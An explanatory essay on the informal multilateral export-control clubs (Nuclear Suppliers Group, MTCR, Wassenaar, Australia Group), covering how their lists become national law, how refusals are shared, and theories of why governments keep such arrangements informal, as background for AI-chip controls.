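# Informal Export-Control Clubs (Nuclear Suppliers Group, Missile Technology Control Regime, Wassenaar Arrangement) and What They Imply for Chip Controls

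## What the export-control clubs are and what makes them informal

An export-control club, officially called a "multilateral export control regime", is a group of supplier states that agree on which sensitive goods their governments should license for export, and on what terms. Of the four clubs, the Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with nuclear goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) with missiles and drones, the Wassenaar Arrangement with conventional arms and a wide range of high technology, and the Australia Group with chemical and biological weapons. No treaty establishes them, and they have no inspectors and no power to punish a member, though the oldest has lasted since 1975.

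The clubs are the obvious precedent for governments that want to control trade in AI chips (the specialised processors that train and run AI models) and in the machines that make those chips. These governments have to decide whether such loose arrangements are good enough or whether they need a treaty and inspectors.

### Licences and the second seller

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most goods don't need one. According to the UK government's *UK strategic export controls 2025*, an exporter in Britain needs a licence for anything on the country's military list or its lists of controlled dual-use items, and the dual-use entries derive from the clubs.

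Dual-use goods are civilian goods, software or technology that also have military uses. Inverters, for example, change the frequency of an electrical supply and are used in lifts and a lot of factory machinery. A few models reach frequencies high enough to drive gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters of that kind, according to Stewart's (2025) *Finally a functional regime*, which draws on British government archives. The officials believed that five other countries (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) made suitable inverters and that six more could probably do so. If any of those eleven sold to Pakistan, a British refusal would lose a British firm the order and at most delay Pakistan. In October 1978 a Department of Trade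 official wrote that export controls seemed a doubtful way to stop proliferation in this case, but accepted them because nothing else looked practicable, and thought it essential to persuade the other possible suppliers to follow. Britain approached them country by country, but never approached a further group that included the Soviet Union, China and India.

A club replaces that round of separate appeals with standing arrangements. The members agree on a control list, the technical list of items that need a licence. When one government refuses a sale, it sends the others a denial notification. Under the no-undercut rule, the others promise not to approve the same sale without first consulting the government that refused, though they can still approve it afterwards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted this procedure for dual-use goods in 1992, and the MTCR has its own version.

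### Who belongs

The member counts below come from the clubs themselves, except the Australia Group's, which is from *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's chapter in the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Club | Began | Goods | Members | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material and equipment, related dual-use goods | 48 | Member since 2004 |
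| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons ingredients and equipment | 43, counting the EU | Outside; application stalled |
| MTCR | 1987 | Missiles, drones, their parts and technology | 35 | Outside; application stalled |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms, dual-use goods | 42 | Outside; application stalled |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of India's first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974, which used a device built with technology that Canada and the United States had supplied. That July, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff came up with the idea of a suppliers' meeting, and the United States invited Britain, France, West Germany, Japan, Canada and the Soviet Union. The seven countries met in London in 1975.

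The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 already obliged its parties not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and a body called the Zangger Committee was working out which exports the treaty covered. France, however, had not joined the treaty and would not accept export rules tied to it. It also told the Americans at the outset that it would not agree to any institution that formalised the results. Stewart shows that Britain pressed for working groups and regular meetings but did not get them. The group was kept informal so that France, a major supplier, would take part.

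Fifteen governments endorsed the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 1978. The group then did not meet again until 1991. According to its own history (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), in 1992 members added a list of dual-use items and began requiring states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear activities before buying nuclear goods. India, Pakistan and Israel are not members. All three have promised the IAEA in writing to follow the guidelines, but the group does not verify such promises. India and Pakistan have both applied to join, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says they were rejected because they are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported in 2016 that China had blocked India's entry at that year's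 meeting. All four clubs decide by consensus, so each member has a veto.

The G7 countries set up the MTCR in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In 1992 its members, who call themselves partners, extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Russia joined in 1995 and India in 2016. Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Israel are not members.

Wassenaar succeeded CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states withheld military technology from the Eastern bloc. Russia, a target of CoCom, is a full member of Wassenaar, which officially has no target. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) repeats its stated aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods anywhere. Membership has grown from 33 founding states to 42, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands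 and South Korea but not Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

The Australia Group works in much the same way. Australia launched it in 1985 after UN investigators traced ingredients of the chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War to Western suppliers.

China has a seat, and therefore a veto, only in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied to the other three clubs in the 2000s. SIPRI attributes the failure of those applications to members' continuing concerns about China's proliferation record and to China's consequent loss of interest. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017) records that China agreed in 1992 to adhere to the missile regime. That promise has no formal standing in the regime today, as the MTCR's *Membership* page lists only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as official adherents.

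### What "informal" means

People who call the clubs informal often mean several things at once. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three features of international agreements: obligation, or how far the rules legally bind states; precision, or how unambiguously the rules define what states must do; and delegation, or how much authority states give third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make new rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for instance, is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority.

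None of the three main clubs legally binds its members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes its guidelines as not legally binding, and its members make a political commitment to apply them through their own national laws. The MTCR calls itself "an informal political understanding", and a government that sells a listed missile engine against its guidelines breaks no legal duty to its fellow members. Wassenaar is a voluntary association without a treaty. Some related international law is binding. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not supply nuclear material or specialised nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires every state to have effective export controls on goods related to weapons of mass destruction, but neither requires a state to adopt a club's list.

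Though the clubs are informal, their control lists are precise. The MTCR's strictest category includes rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The Nuclear Suppliers Group drafts its dual-use entries narrowly. In 2023, Brockmann and Héau report, its members adjusted the diameters in the entry for composite tubes to match those of controlled centrifuges. Wassenaar's munitions list alone has 22 categories. Members revise the regime's lists every year, and in 2025 they rewrote entries on lasers and imaging sensors and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance.

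The control lists specify exactly which items need a licence, but the rules on whether to grant one are much vaguer. MTCR partners apply a "strong presumption of denial" to the most dangerous items and export them only on "rare occasions", and each government decides for itself which cases qualify. The nuclear guidelines require the exporting government to satisfy itself that a transfer will not contribute to proliferation. Wassenaar members have to decide what counts as destabilising. A few rules are firm, such as the MTCR's absolute ban on exporting production facilities for its strictest category and the nuclear group's safeguards condition. Otherwise, a member can follow the list exactly and still approve a sale that its partners strongly oppose.

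The clubs delegate very little. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the papers and keeps the records, the United States runs the information-sharing system and Germany hosts the website. The group takes no collective decisions on licence applications. France does the equivalent clerical work for the MTCR, which has no procedure for checking compliance; when a question arises about a partner's exports, the governments concerned talk to each other. Only Wassenaar has a permanent secretariat, a small office in Vienna that supports meetings rather than supervising members. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the club has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. The secretariat does not amount to delegation in the sense Abbott and colleagues have in mind,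 since nobody in it can rule on whether a member has broken the rules.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group does rely on one formal outside check, inspection by the IAEA. As a condition of sale, the buyer must have an agreement with the IAEA that lets inspectors visit its nuclear sites, but nobody inspects the sellers. Missiles and conventional arms have no standing inspectorate for buyers or sellers.

So the clubs are low on obligation, high on precision (for the lists, at least) and low on delegation. Abbott and colleagues put the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 and technical standards in the same row of their scheme. They suggest that states choose this form either because a binding rule is politically out of reach, which fits the French story well, or because the rules are coordination standards, which everyone has reason to follow as long as they expect others to. The second reason fits the clubs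 less well. Nobody gains by making a different plug socket once all sides have agreed on one, but a supplier of centrifuge parts may gain most by selling when everyone else has refused. Much of the disagreement over whether the clubs need harder rules is about how strong that temptation is and what holds it in check.

### What "effective" means

Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave results out of their definition of a "legalised" agreement, because if the definition included compliance, nobody could ask whether legal form improves compliance. Similar care is useful with the word "effective". *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, by Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, argues that for international institutions generally, we should settle what the word means before working out how to measure it. For export-control clubs it has three reasonable meanings, and a club can be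 effective in one sense but not in another.

- Adoption: members change their laws and licensing to match what the club agreed.
- Refusal: suppliers turn down sales they would otherwise have made.
- Impact: the buyer's weapons programme slows down or stops because of it.

The clubs do well at getting governments to adopt their decisions, which is easy to check because governments publish their laws. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list in September 2026 to match decisions that Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had made in 2025.

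Adding an item to a control list only means that exporters must ask permission to sell it, which the government can grant. Refusals are also hard to interpret. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reports that members have refused listed items to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Doubtful buyers may have stopped asking, the controls may rarely block sales, or members might have refused those buyers even without the club. A refusal is evidence that a club works only if the government would not have refused on its own, and the number of refusals doesn't show whether that was the case.

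Whether refusing a sale will have much effect is just as uncertain, as Pakistan's case shows. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, which would have opened one route to bomb material. Under American pressure, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the sale. The pressure came mostly through private diplomacy, so the club deserves limited credit. Pakistan pressed on with the other route, enrichment, by buying dual-use parts that no agreed list yet covered. By 1978, the year the IAEA published the club's guidelines, Pakistan had working centrifuges, according to Stewart.

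Iraq later exploited the same gap. The Nuclear Suppliers Group concedes in its history, without naming the country, that the controls in force by the early 1990s had not prevented a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty from running a secret weapons programme. Iraq planned to buy dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and use them to build the items that were covered. The programme would still have gone ahead if every supplier had had flawless laws and enforced them fully, so adoption alone is not evidence of impact.

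It is also risky to assume that a weapons programme stalled because a club refused sales. The programme may have run out of money or lacked good engineers, or the government may have changed its mind. Judging a club's impact means comparing what the buyer managed with what it would have managed if the parts had been freely on sale. For a secret programme, that comparison usually has to wait for evidence from archives, defectors or inspectors.

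## How a non-binding list becomes enforceable national law

A club's control list has no legal force until a member government writes the entries into its own regulations. A firm that then ships a listed item without a licence breaks its own country's law. Tritium targets illustrate this process well because the US government published one rule before the club acted and another afterwards. Tritium is a heavy form of hydrogen that makes fission weapons more powerful. Reactor operators can make it by exposing lithium to neutrons, and a target is the lithium-filled assembly they put in the reactor.

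### From a proposal to a list entry

In 2016 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list did not cover targets for producing tritium. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports, acted before the group did. Its *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations To Add Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2016) required a licence to send the targets, or the technology for making them, anywhere except Canada. The rule took effect on 8 August, the day it was published, because BIS thought advance warning might lead firms to rush orders out.

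BIS put the targets in a temporary category for sensitive items that have no list entry yet. An item can stay there for one year. BIS can grant two one-year extensions, but only if the government has proposed a control to the relevant club. Any further extension requires a senior official to find that it serves the national interest. BIS says it prefers multilateral controls "when practical", and the time limit forces American officials to take their case to the club, find another classification or let the control lapse.

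*Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the IAEA circulates for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, describes how the group usually handles a proposal to amend its control lists. A Consultative Group, which meets between the annual plenaries, can refer technical questions to a Technical Experts Group. The experts consider whether an entry is obsolete, whether its technical parameters need changing and whether a new technology belongs on the list. They report to the Consultative Group, and the plenary decides by consensus. The chair then asks the IAEA to publish the amended list. A full review of the lists between 2010 and 2013 produced 54 amendments. Wassenaar's Experts Group does similar work before the Wassenaar plenary each December.

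The nuclear group's members accepted the American proposal in June 2017. The group keeps its meetings confidential, so there is no public record of who objected to what, but the wording changed. The temporary American rule covered any lithium target designed for use in a reactor core. The later entry covers only targets with lithium enriched in lithium-6, but it also applies to other ways of irradiating them and to specially designed components such as lithium pellets and coated cladding.

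### From the list to national law

On 5 April 2018, ten months after the Nuclear Suppliers Group's decision, the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave targets for producing tritium a permanent entry, numbered 1A231, on the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of dual-use goods. The bureau's *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018) describes this as fulfilling a US commitment to the group, although no treaty required it. The entry also covers re-exports, so a foreign company that has bought American targets may need US permission to sell them on.

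According to *Changes to US Export Licensing for Targets Used to Make Tritium* (2018), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, exporters no longer needed a licence under the new rule to send the targets to members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group other than China. A club therefore makes some trade easier, because a government has less reason to check sales to other suppliers once they control the same item. The exception for China shows that each member still decides how far it trusts the others.

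The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), which contains the amended international list, appeared only in October 2019. The entry had by then been part of American law for eighteen months. That order of events is unusual. More often the club publishes first and national law catches up later, sometimes much later:

- BIS implemented the missile regime's 2017 changes in August 2018, revising seventeen entries, as it reported in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations Based on the 2017 Missile Technology Control Regime* (2018).
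- Wassenaar's decisions of December 2019 reached the American list in March 2021, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021).
- BIS adopted the nuclear group's 2019 changes in August 2023, together with those of 2022, according to WorldECR's *US amends EAR to conform with export controls agreed with NSG* (2023).

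The letter announcing the 2019 changes to the nuclear list sets no deadline for adopting them. Members promise only to implement the list "in accordance with their respective national legislation", so two members may for a time be working from different versions of a supposedly common list. Global Affairs Canada at least publishes, in its export guide, which version of each club's list Canadian law incorporates.

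The European Union's equivalent of the Commerce Control List is Annex I to its *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), which merges the dual-use lists of all four clubs, plus items from the Chemical Weapons Convention, into one catalogue. An earlier version, the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2018), was "directly applicable in all Member States", so customs officers and courts in every EU country applied it without any national parliament passing a law. National authorities still decide on licences, so the same order can receive different decisions in Paris and Warsaw.

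South Africa took a shorter route to the same result. In 2002 its trade minister declared everything on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list to be controlled goods, simply by citing the IAEA document that contained the list. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Declaration of Certain Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials and Related Technology Items* (2002) has its legal basis in a 1993 act of parliament.

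### The licence and the refusal

If a foreign research institute orders lithium pellets for tritium targets from an American manufacturer, BIS considers whether the stated use makes sense for that buyer, how significant the pellets are for nuclear purposes and what guarantees the buyer offers. It also considers whether anyone in the deal has taken part in illegal procurement or been turned down before, and the importing country's record on non-proliferation. Under the nuclear group's guidelines, suppliers should obtain a statement of where and how the buyer will use the goods, and an assurance that they will not be used in a nuclear explosive. Suppliers should refuse when there is an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Conscientious officials in different countries could read the same file and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

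If BIS refuses, the institute can try a manufacturer in another country. Governments foresaw this problem when drafting the dual-use rules. An archive's summary of a British Foreign Office file, *Pages 41-43 from FCO 177-101* (2023), records the view that publishing a list through the IAEA would do little to create obligations, and that governments would also need to exchange information, consult each other and align licensing policy. The drafters proposed a separate memorandum of understanding for this. The group's denial notifications and no-undercut rule supply much of what was missing.

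In our example, a member that receives the same order after the American refusal must consult Washington before approving it. According to BIS's *Missile Technology FAQs*, which date from before 2013, this rule covers the same or similar items going to the same end-user. A buyer may therefore avoid the consultation by setting up a new company, unless officials recognise who is behind it.

BIS says that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the MTCR and the Australia Group all have a no-undercut rule. The MTCR's public *Guidelines for Transfer* do not mention one and commit governments only to exchange relevant information "as necessary and appropriate". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* confirms that the rule exists, but adds that members' reporting of refusals is often slow or absent. The rule also protects firms. The U.S. Department of Commerce has written that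 it prevents unfair commercial advantage among members, since a government that refuses a sale does not want an ally's company to profit by making it.

Wassenaar's founding text, reprinted in its *Basic Documents* (2015), makes each decision to sell the "sole responsibility" of the member concerned, and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. A member that approves a sale another has refused must tell the rest afterwards, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. This duty applies only if the transaction is essentially identical, the refusal came within the previous three years, and the item is on the Sensitive or Very Sensitive parts of the dual-use list. For other items on that list, a member can undercut another without reporting it under this provision.

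Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule, a government that refused a licence can explain its reasons before the goods ship, whereas under Wassenaar's it may not learn of the sale until two months after a partner has issued the licence.

### The missile regime's categories and threshold

The MTCR divides its list into two categories. Category I, the stricter one, covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, and the facilities for producing them. Category II covers everything else on the list, including propellants, gyroscopes, composite materials, test equipment, and complete rockets and drones that reach 300 kilometres with a smaller payload.

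Governments review Category II exports case by case. The presumption of denial for Category I applies whatever the item's intended use, so a space programme gets no automatic exemption. A government that approves a Category I export must obtain binding undertakings from the buyer's government and must itself take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. The presumption also applies to Category II items and unlisted missiles if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use them to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

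A numerical threshold invites sellers to advertise something just under it. Imagine a rocket on sale with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 700 kilograms. On the brochure's figures it falls short of the 300-kilometre line and is not even in Category II as a complete system. But a customer could fit a lighter warhead, and a lighter rocket flies further. Rocket engineers calculate the effect with a standard formula:

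speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the fuel is gone)

Suppose the rocket weighs 1,100 kilograms empty, carries 3,800 kilograms of propellant and has an exhaust speed of 2.3 kilometres per second, and that it loses 0.95 kilometres per second to gravity and air resistance on the way up. Its range is roughly the square of its remaining speed divided by the acceleration due to gravity.

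| Payload | Mass at launch | Mass when the fuel is gone | Speed after losses | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 kg | 5,600 kg | 1,800 kg | 1.66 km/s | about 280 km |
| 500 kg | 5,400 kg | 1,600 kg | 1.85 km/s | about 350 km |

These figures are invented for a simplified rocket, and the calculation ignores the distance it covers while the engine is burning. Still, removing 200 kilograms of payload adds around 70 kilometres of range, enough to put the rocket well inside Category I.

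Under the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), governments must take account of the ability to trade payload for range. They must also calculate range from the system's design, assuming full tanks and the trajectory that takes it furthest, and ignore any operational restrictions. A seller therefore can't get under the threshold by shipping the rocket with a software limit or advising the customer to fill the tanks halfway. For drones, range means the one-way distance at the most economical speed and height, even if the radio link to the operator fails at a much shorter distance. A drone that can fly 160 kilometres out and 160 back therefore has a range of at least 320 kilometres.

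### Goods that are on no list

Iraq's purchases before 1991 showed that a determined buyer can use parts that fall just outside a control list. Catch-all controls address this by requiring a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the item is meant for a weapons programme. The missile regime added such a provision in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did so in 2004.

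The missile guidelines describe two ways the control can begin. In one, the authorities inform the exporter that the goods may be intended for missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and the exporter then needs permission. In the other, the exporter already knows this and must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The American version is wider. As BIS describes it, exporters need a licence for any item bound for a rocket or drone project in certain listed countries if the range is 300 kilometres or more or if they do not know the project's characteristics.

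A refusal under a catch-all carries less weight with other members than a refusal of a listed item. The missile regime's no-undercut rule does not cover catch-all refusals, although BIS says that many countries take them into account. The nuclear guidelines only encourage members to share information about them. A government can therefore use a catch-all to stop a sale of ordinary-looking machine tools, but the buyer remains fairly free to order them elsewhere. Catch-all controls also depend on somebody knowing what the goods are for, so a buyer with a plausible cover story can defeat them if the exporter asks no questions.

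### How the lists reach countries outside the clubs

A government can promise to follow a club's rules without joining. For the nuclear guidelines, it sends a letter to the IAEA's director general, which the agency publishes. Adherence brings no rights in the group, but the members consider it if the country later applies to join. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Israel follows the missile guidelines but is neither a member of the regime nor an official adherent. These promises are easy to make, so they are best read as statements of intent until a government passes a law.

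The EU list is already law and is in one place, so a country that wants a modern control system can copy Annex I instead of combining four clubs' lists itself. SIPRI reports that the EU's use of the clubs' lists supports their adoption internationally, and that many non-members use them as their main reference. Within the EU, the dual-use lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the missile regime bind exporters even in member states outside those clubs. Cyprus is absent from the membership that Wassenaar published in December 2025, and Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia are outside the missile regime. However, a country that copies Annex I now also copies controls on some items, such as quantum computers, that Wassenaar discussed without reaching agreement.

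UN Security Council Resolution 1540 legally requires countries to have effective export controls, whether or not they belong to the clubs. The duty extends to the means of delivering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to controls over end-users. But each government must work out for itself which controls are effective and appropriate. The resolution does not require a license for any particular machine or the refusal of any particular buyer, and it does not cover conventional weapons, which are Wassenaar's main concern.

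Supplier states have given Resolution 1540 some practical weight. Under the nuclear guidelines that the IAEA published in 2019, a supplier should consider whether the buyer's country has failed to maintain the effective export and transshipment controls that the resolution requires. Such a failure is a reason to refuse the sale, because the goods may be diverted to someone else. A country that wants to import advanced equipment thus has a commercial motive to pass an export-control law, even if it makes little such equipment itself. In March 2026 Kenya, which belongs to none of the clubs, published *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026), which provides for a national control list, a licensing system and controls on end use.

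Exporting firms also spread the rules abroad. Before selling a listed dual-use item to a country that does not follow the guidelines, a nuclear supplier should obtain a promise that nobody will pass it to a third country without the supplier's consent. The buyer thus accepts an export restriction even if its own law imposes none. Wassenaar publishes guidelines, updated in 2025, for companies' internal compliance programmes, which are procedures for classifying products, checking customers and stopping doubtful orders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has similar guidance and held workshops with industry in 2019 and 2024. A manufacturer with factories in several countries may find it easier to run the same checks everywhere than to track where it can relax them. This channel probably works better with large firms that have a lot to lose than with a small trading company set up to handle one shipment.

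### Who can be punished

National governments enforce the clubs' controls through their own laws. Under the nuclear guidelines, suppliers should have licensing regulations, enforcement measures and penalties for violations. Once those are in place, customs officers can stop a crate of lithium pellets and prosecutors can take the exporter to court. Prosecutors do not need to prove that the club's list is binding, because the offence is against domestic law. A firm's legal risk depends on where it is, and the Arms Control Association notes that governments implement the missile guidelines to varying degrees.

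These laws are aimed at exporters. If a government licenses an export that the guidelines would have it refuse, the export is legal and the firm cannot be prosecuted. The missile guidelines leave the decision to the government's "sole and sovereign judgement". The United States has its own sanctions for some missile sales, but the missile regime has none.

American drone policy illustrates this. In July 2020, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports, the United States began treating some Category I drones with top speeds below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in Category II, partly to sell more of them. The U.S. government argued that rigidly applying the presumption of refusal put members at a disadvantage as more suppliers emerged outside the regime. The 300-kilometre and 500-kilogram figures stayed on the list. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in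 *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* that the Biden administration later allowed more flexibility for certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers going to partners with strong export controls, but still excluded complete production facilities.

Washington could make both changes without the other members' consent, since each government interprets the guidelines for itself. Changing the list would have required consensus. A collective penalty would also require consensus, so the member facing punishment could veto it.

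## The case that informality is why the clubs work

Some political scientists see informality as an advantage for the clubs, even though no club can penalise a member without that member's consent. They argue that nobody can force a sovereign state to keep a treaty either, so governments lose little by doing without one and gain an arrangement they can set up fast, change often and discuss in private.

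### What a treaty would add

The classic statement of this view is Charles Lipson's 1991 article "Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?", reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2006). Lipson starts from ordinary contracts, where a court can make a builder pay if he takes a deposit and never turns up. States have no such court above them, so Lipson calls the term "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" in international affairs. A treaty, like an informal agreement, lasts because each party still thinks it gains more by keeping the deal than by ending it.

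A treaty adds a signal of commitment because a government that signs in public and wins its legislature's approval stakes its reputation on the promise. If it breaks its word, future partners will trust it less. Lipson thinks this loss of trust matters, though it is often not decisive. Governments still choose informal agreements so they can act quickly, avoid a visible pledge, avoid ratification, and change the terms later.

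Ratification would be a serious burden for an export-control club. If Wassenaar's lists were treaty text, up to 42 countries might have to ratify each year's changes. One of Lipson's examples is the SALT II treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which took American and Soviet negotiators seven years. The US Senate never approved it, although both governments informally kept to its limits for years. A treaty could put the technical list in an annex that officials may amend without ratification, so this argument for informality is stronger for the basic commitments than for the lists.

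Lipson expects governments to prefer treaties when they can foresee the costs and benefits and check on each other. Missiles and bombers take years to build and satellites can see them, so arms control agreements are usually treaties. OPEC members set their quotas informally because the oil market changes too fast for treaties, even though their national incomes depend on those quotas. Dual-use technology is more like the oil market, since a sensor that only armies could afford may be in ordinary cars ten years later.

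Privacy is especially valuable in export control, and Lipson gives an example. After the Second World War, the United States wanted Western Europe to join its embargo on the Soviet bloc. The European governments reluctantly agreed, but insisted on secrecy because the embargo was so unpopular at home. They could hardly have put a secret treaty through their parliaments. But the secrecy also led Congress to believe that the Europeans were not helping, and in 1951 it passed a law to cut off aid to allies that stayed out.

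Today's clubs publish their control lists and keep their discussions of particular buyers confidential. That seems a sensible compromise, because a buyer would learn from a public denial notification that officials had seen through its cover story.

In the same Simmons and Steinberg volume, Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin argue that more precise and binding trade rules change what domestic interest groups know and how they organise, which can make further agreement harder. They point out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was enough to sustain widespread liberalisation despite its weak legal machinery. By analogy, a machine-tool maker that does not bother to oppose a political guideline might lobby hard against a treaty that permanently closed one of its markets.

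### Counting informal organisations

Lipson wrote about agreements in general, many of them one-off bargains. The clubs also hold regular meetings, which makes them organisations of a sort. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, a draft of work they published in 2013, argue that governments prefer such bodies to formal ones when they want to keep their autonomy, avoid binding commitments, control who learns what, and bargain with little effort.

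They also warn that formalising an informal arrangement may undermine it, in which case governments should leave it alone. They give no worked example of this, and their longest example, English football, shows formalisation helping. Thirteen London clubs met in 1862 to agree on common rules, but disputes continued after the rules were written, and the clubs needed a formal association to settle them. The danger is clearer in export controls. France would not have joined a formal suppliers' organisation in 1975, so a treaty might have left out one of the few countries that could sell a reprocessing plant.

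*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal 2020) defines an informal intergovernmental organisation as a high-level association of three or more states with explicitly shared expectations and recurrent meetings but no treaty or secretariat. Its example is the MTCR. The paper identifies 149 such bodies, starting with the Concert of Europe in 1815, and traces what had become of them by 2017.

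| Outcome | Bodies |
|---|---|
| Still without a treaty or secretariat | 94 |
| Added a permanent secretariat | 21 |
| Adopted a treaty | 4 |
| Did both | 11 |
| Died without replacement | 19 |

These informal bodies have lasted longer than Lipson's description of informal bargains as mostly "transitory arrangements" would suggest. The 94 that have stayed informal are 19 years old on average, and only 13 per cent of the full set have ceased to exist, against 34 per cent of 528 formal organisations created since 1815. Security is the main business of 32 per cent of informal bodies but only 4 per cent of formal organisations. Vabulas and Snidal attribute this difference to governments' wish to protect their sovereignty and their secrets. For instance, suppliers may want everyone to know the standards for nuclear exports without revealing the information they use to apply them.

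These figures are weaker evidence for the clubs than they look. The informal bodies are younger, as Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge, so they have had less time to dissolve. The search was also more likely to find established bodies, and a club that met three times in the 1960s and then disbanded may have left no records. The 2011 list had only 29 entries, and it included the Nuclear Suppliers Group but wrongly listed the Australia Group under nuclear non-proliferation.

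The definition also excludes bodies with a permanent secretariat, such as Wassenaar, so the durability of purely informal bodies is evidence about the nuclear and missile clubs at most. Other researchers define informal bodies differently and get different totals. Biedermann and Stephen's *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* cites estimates of more than 200 active informal organisations. Roger's *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2016) reports that informal bodies make up as much as a third of all active intergovernmental organisations, but its category can include Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, which has a secretariat in Singapore.

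The biggest problem is deciding when a body counts as alive. Vabulas and Snidal treat a body as dead after ten years without activity and date its death to the last meeting. On a strict reading, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 13-year gap in meetings means it died in the late 1970s and came back, unless its members' continued use of the guidelines counts as activity. Governments also have little reason to close an informal body that has stopped being useful, because keeping it requires almost no resources.

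A quarter of the bodies in the dataset did become more formal, and the 11 that acquired both a treaty and a secretariat took more than 20 years on average to get there. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) examines why some governments later hand more authority to informal bodies, having chosen them partly because the design limits how much they can hand over. *Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022) studies international organisations more broadly and hypothesises that open-ended founding agreements let members discover new uses for an organisation and delegate more to it over time.

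The export-control clubs fit this hypothesis badly. Wassenaar's stated aim is very open-ended, but its secretariat has gained no authority over members in three decades, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group still has no secretariat. The consensus rule probably explains much of this, since any member can block a transfer of authority.

### Two suppliers and one contract

If no court enforces a government's promise to refuse a sale, it will keep the promise only if something else outweighs the temptation to sell. A small example with invented figures shows when that can happen.

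Two countries, A and B, can each make equipment that a foreign weapons programme wants. The contract pays the seller 10. If the buyer gets the equipment, each country suffers a harm of 7 from living in a more dangerous world, whichever of them sold it. If both are willing to sell, they split the contract.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −7, B gets 3 |
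| **A sells** | A gets 3, B gets −7 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

Suppose A expects B to refuse. Selling then gives A 3 (the 10 from the contract minus the harm of 7), while refusing gives 0. If A expects B to sell, the harm will happen anyway, so A does better to sell too, taking half the contract and ending up with −2 instead of −7. A therefore gains by selling whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both sell and get −2, though each would have got 0 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

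If the harm were more than 10, a lone seller would lose by selling, so each country would refuse as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A club would then only need to reassure its members. If the harm were less than 5, both countries would rather share the contract than refuse it, and they would have no reason to form a club. The difficult cases are those where the harm is between 5 and 10.

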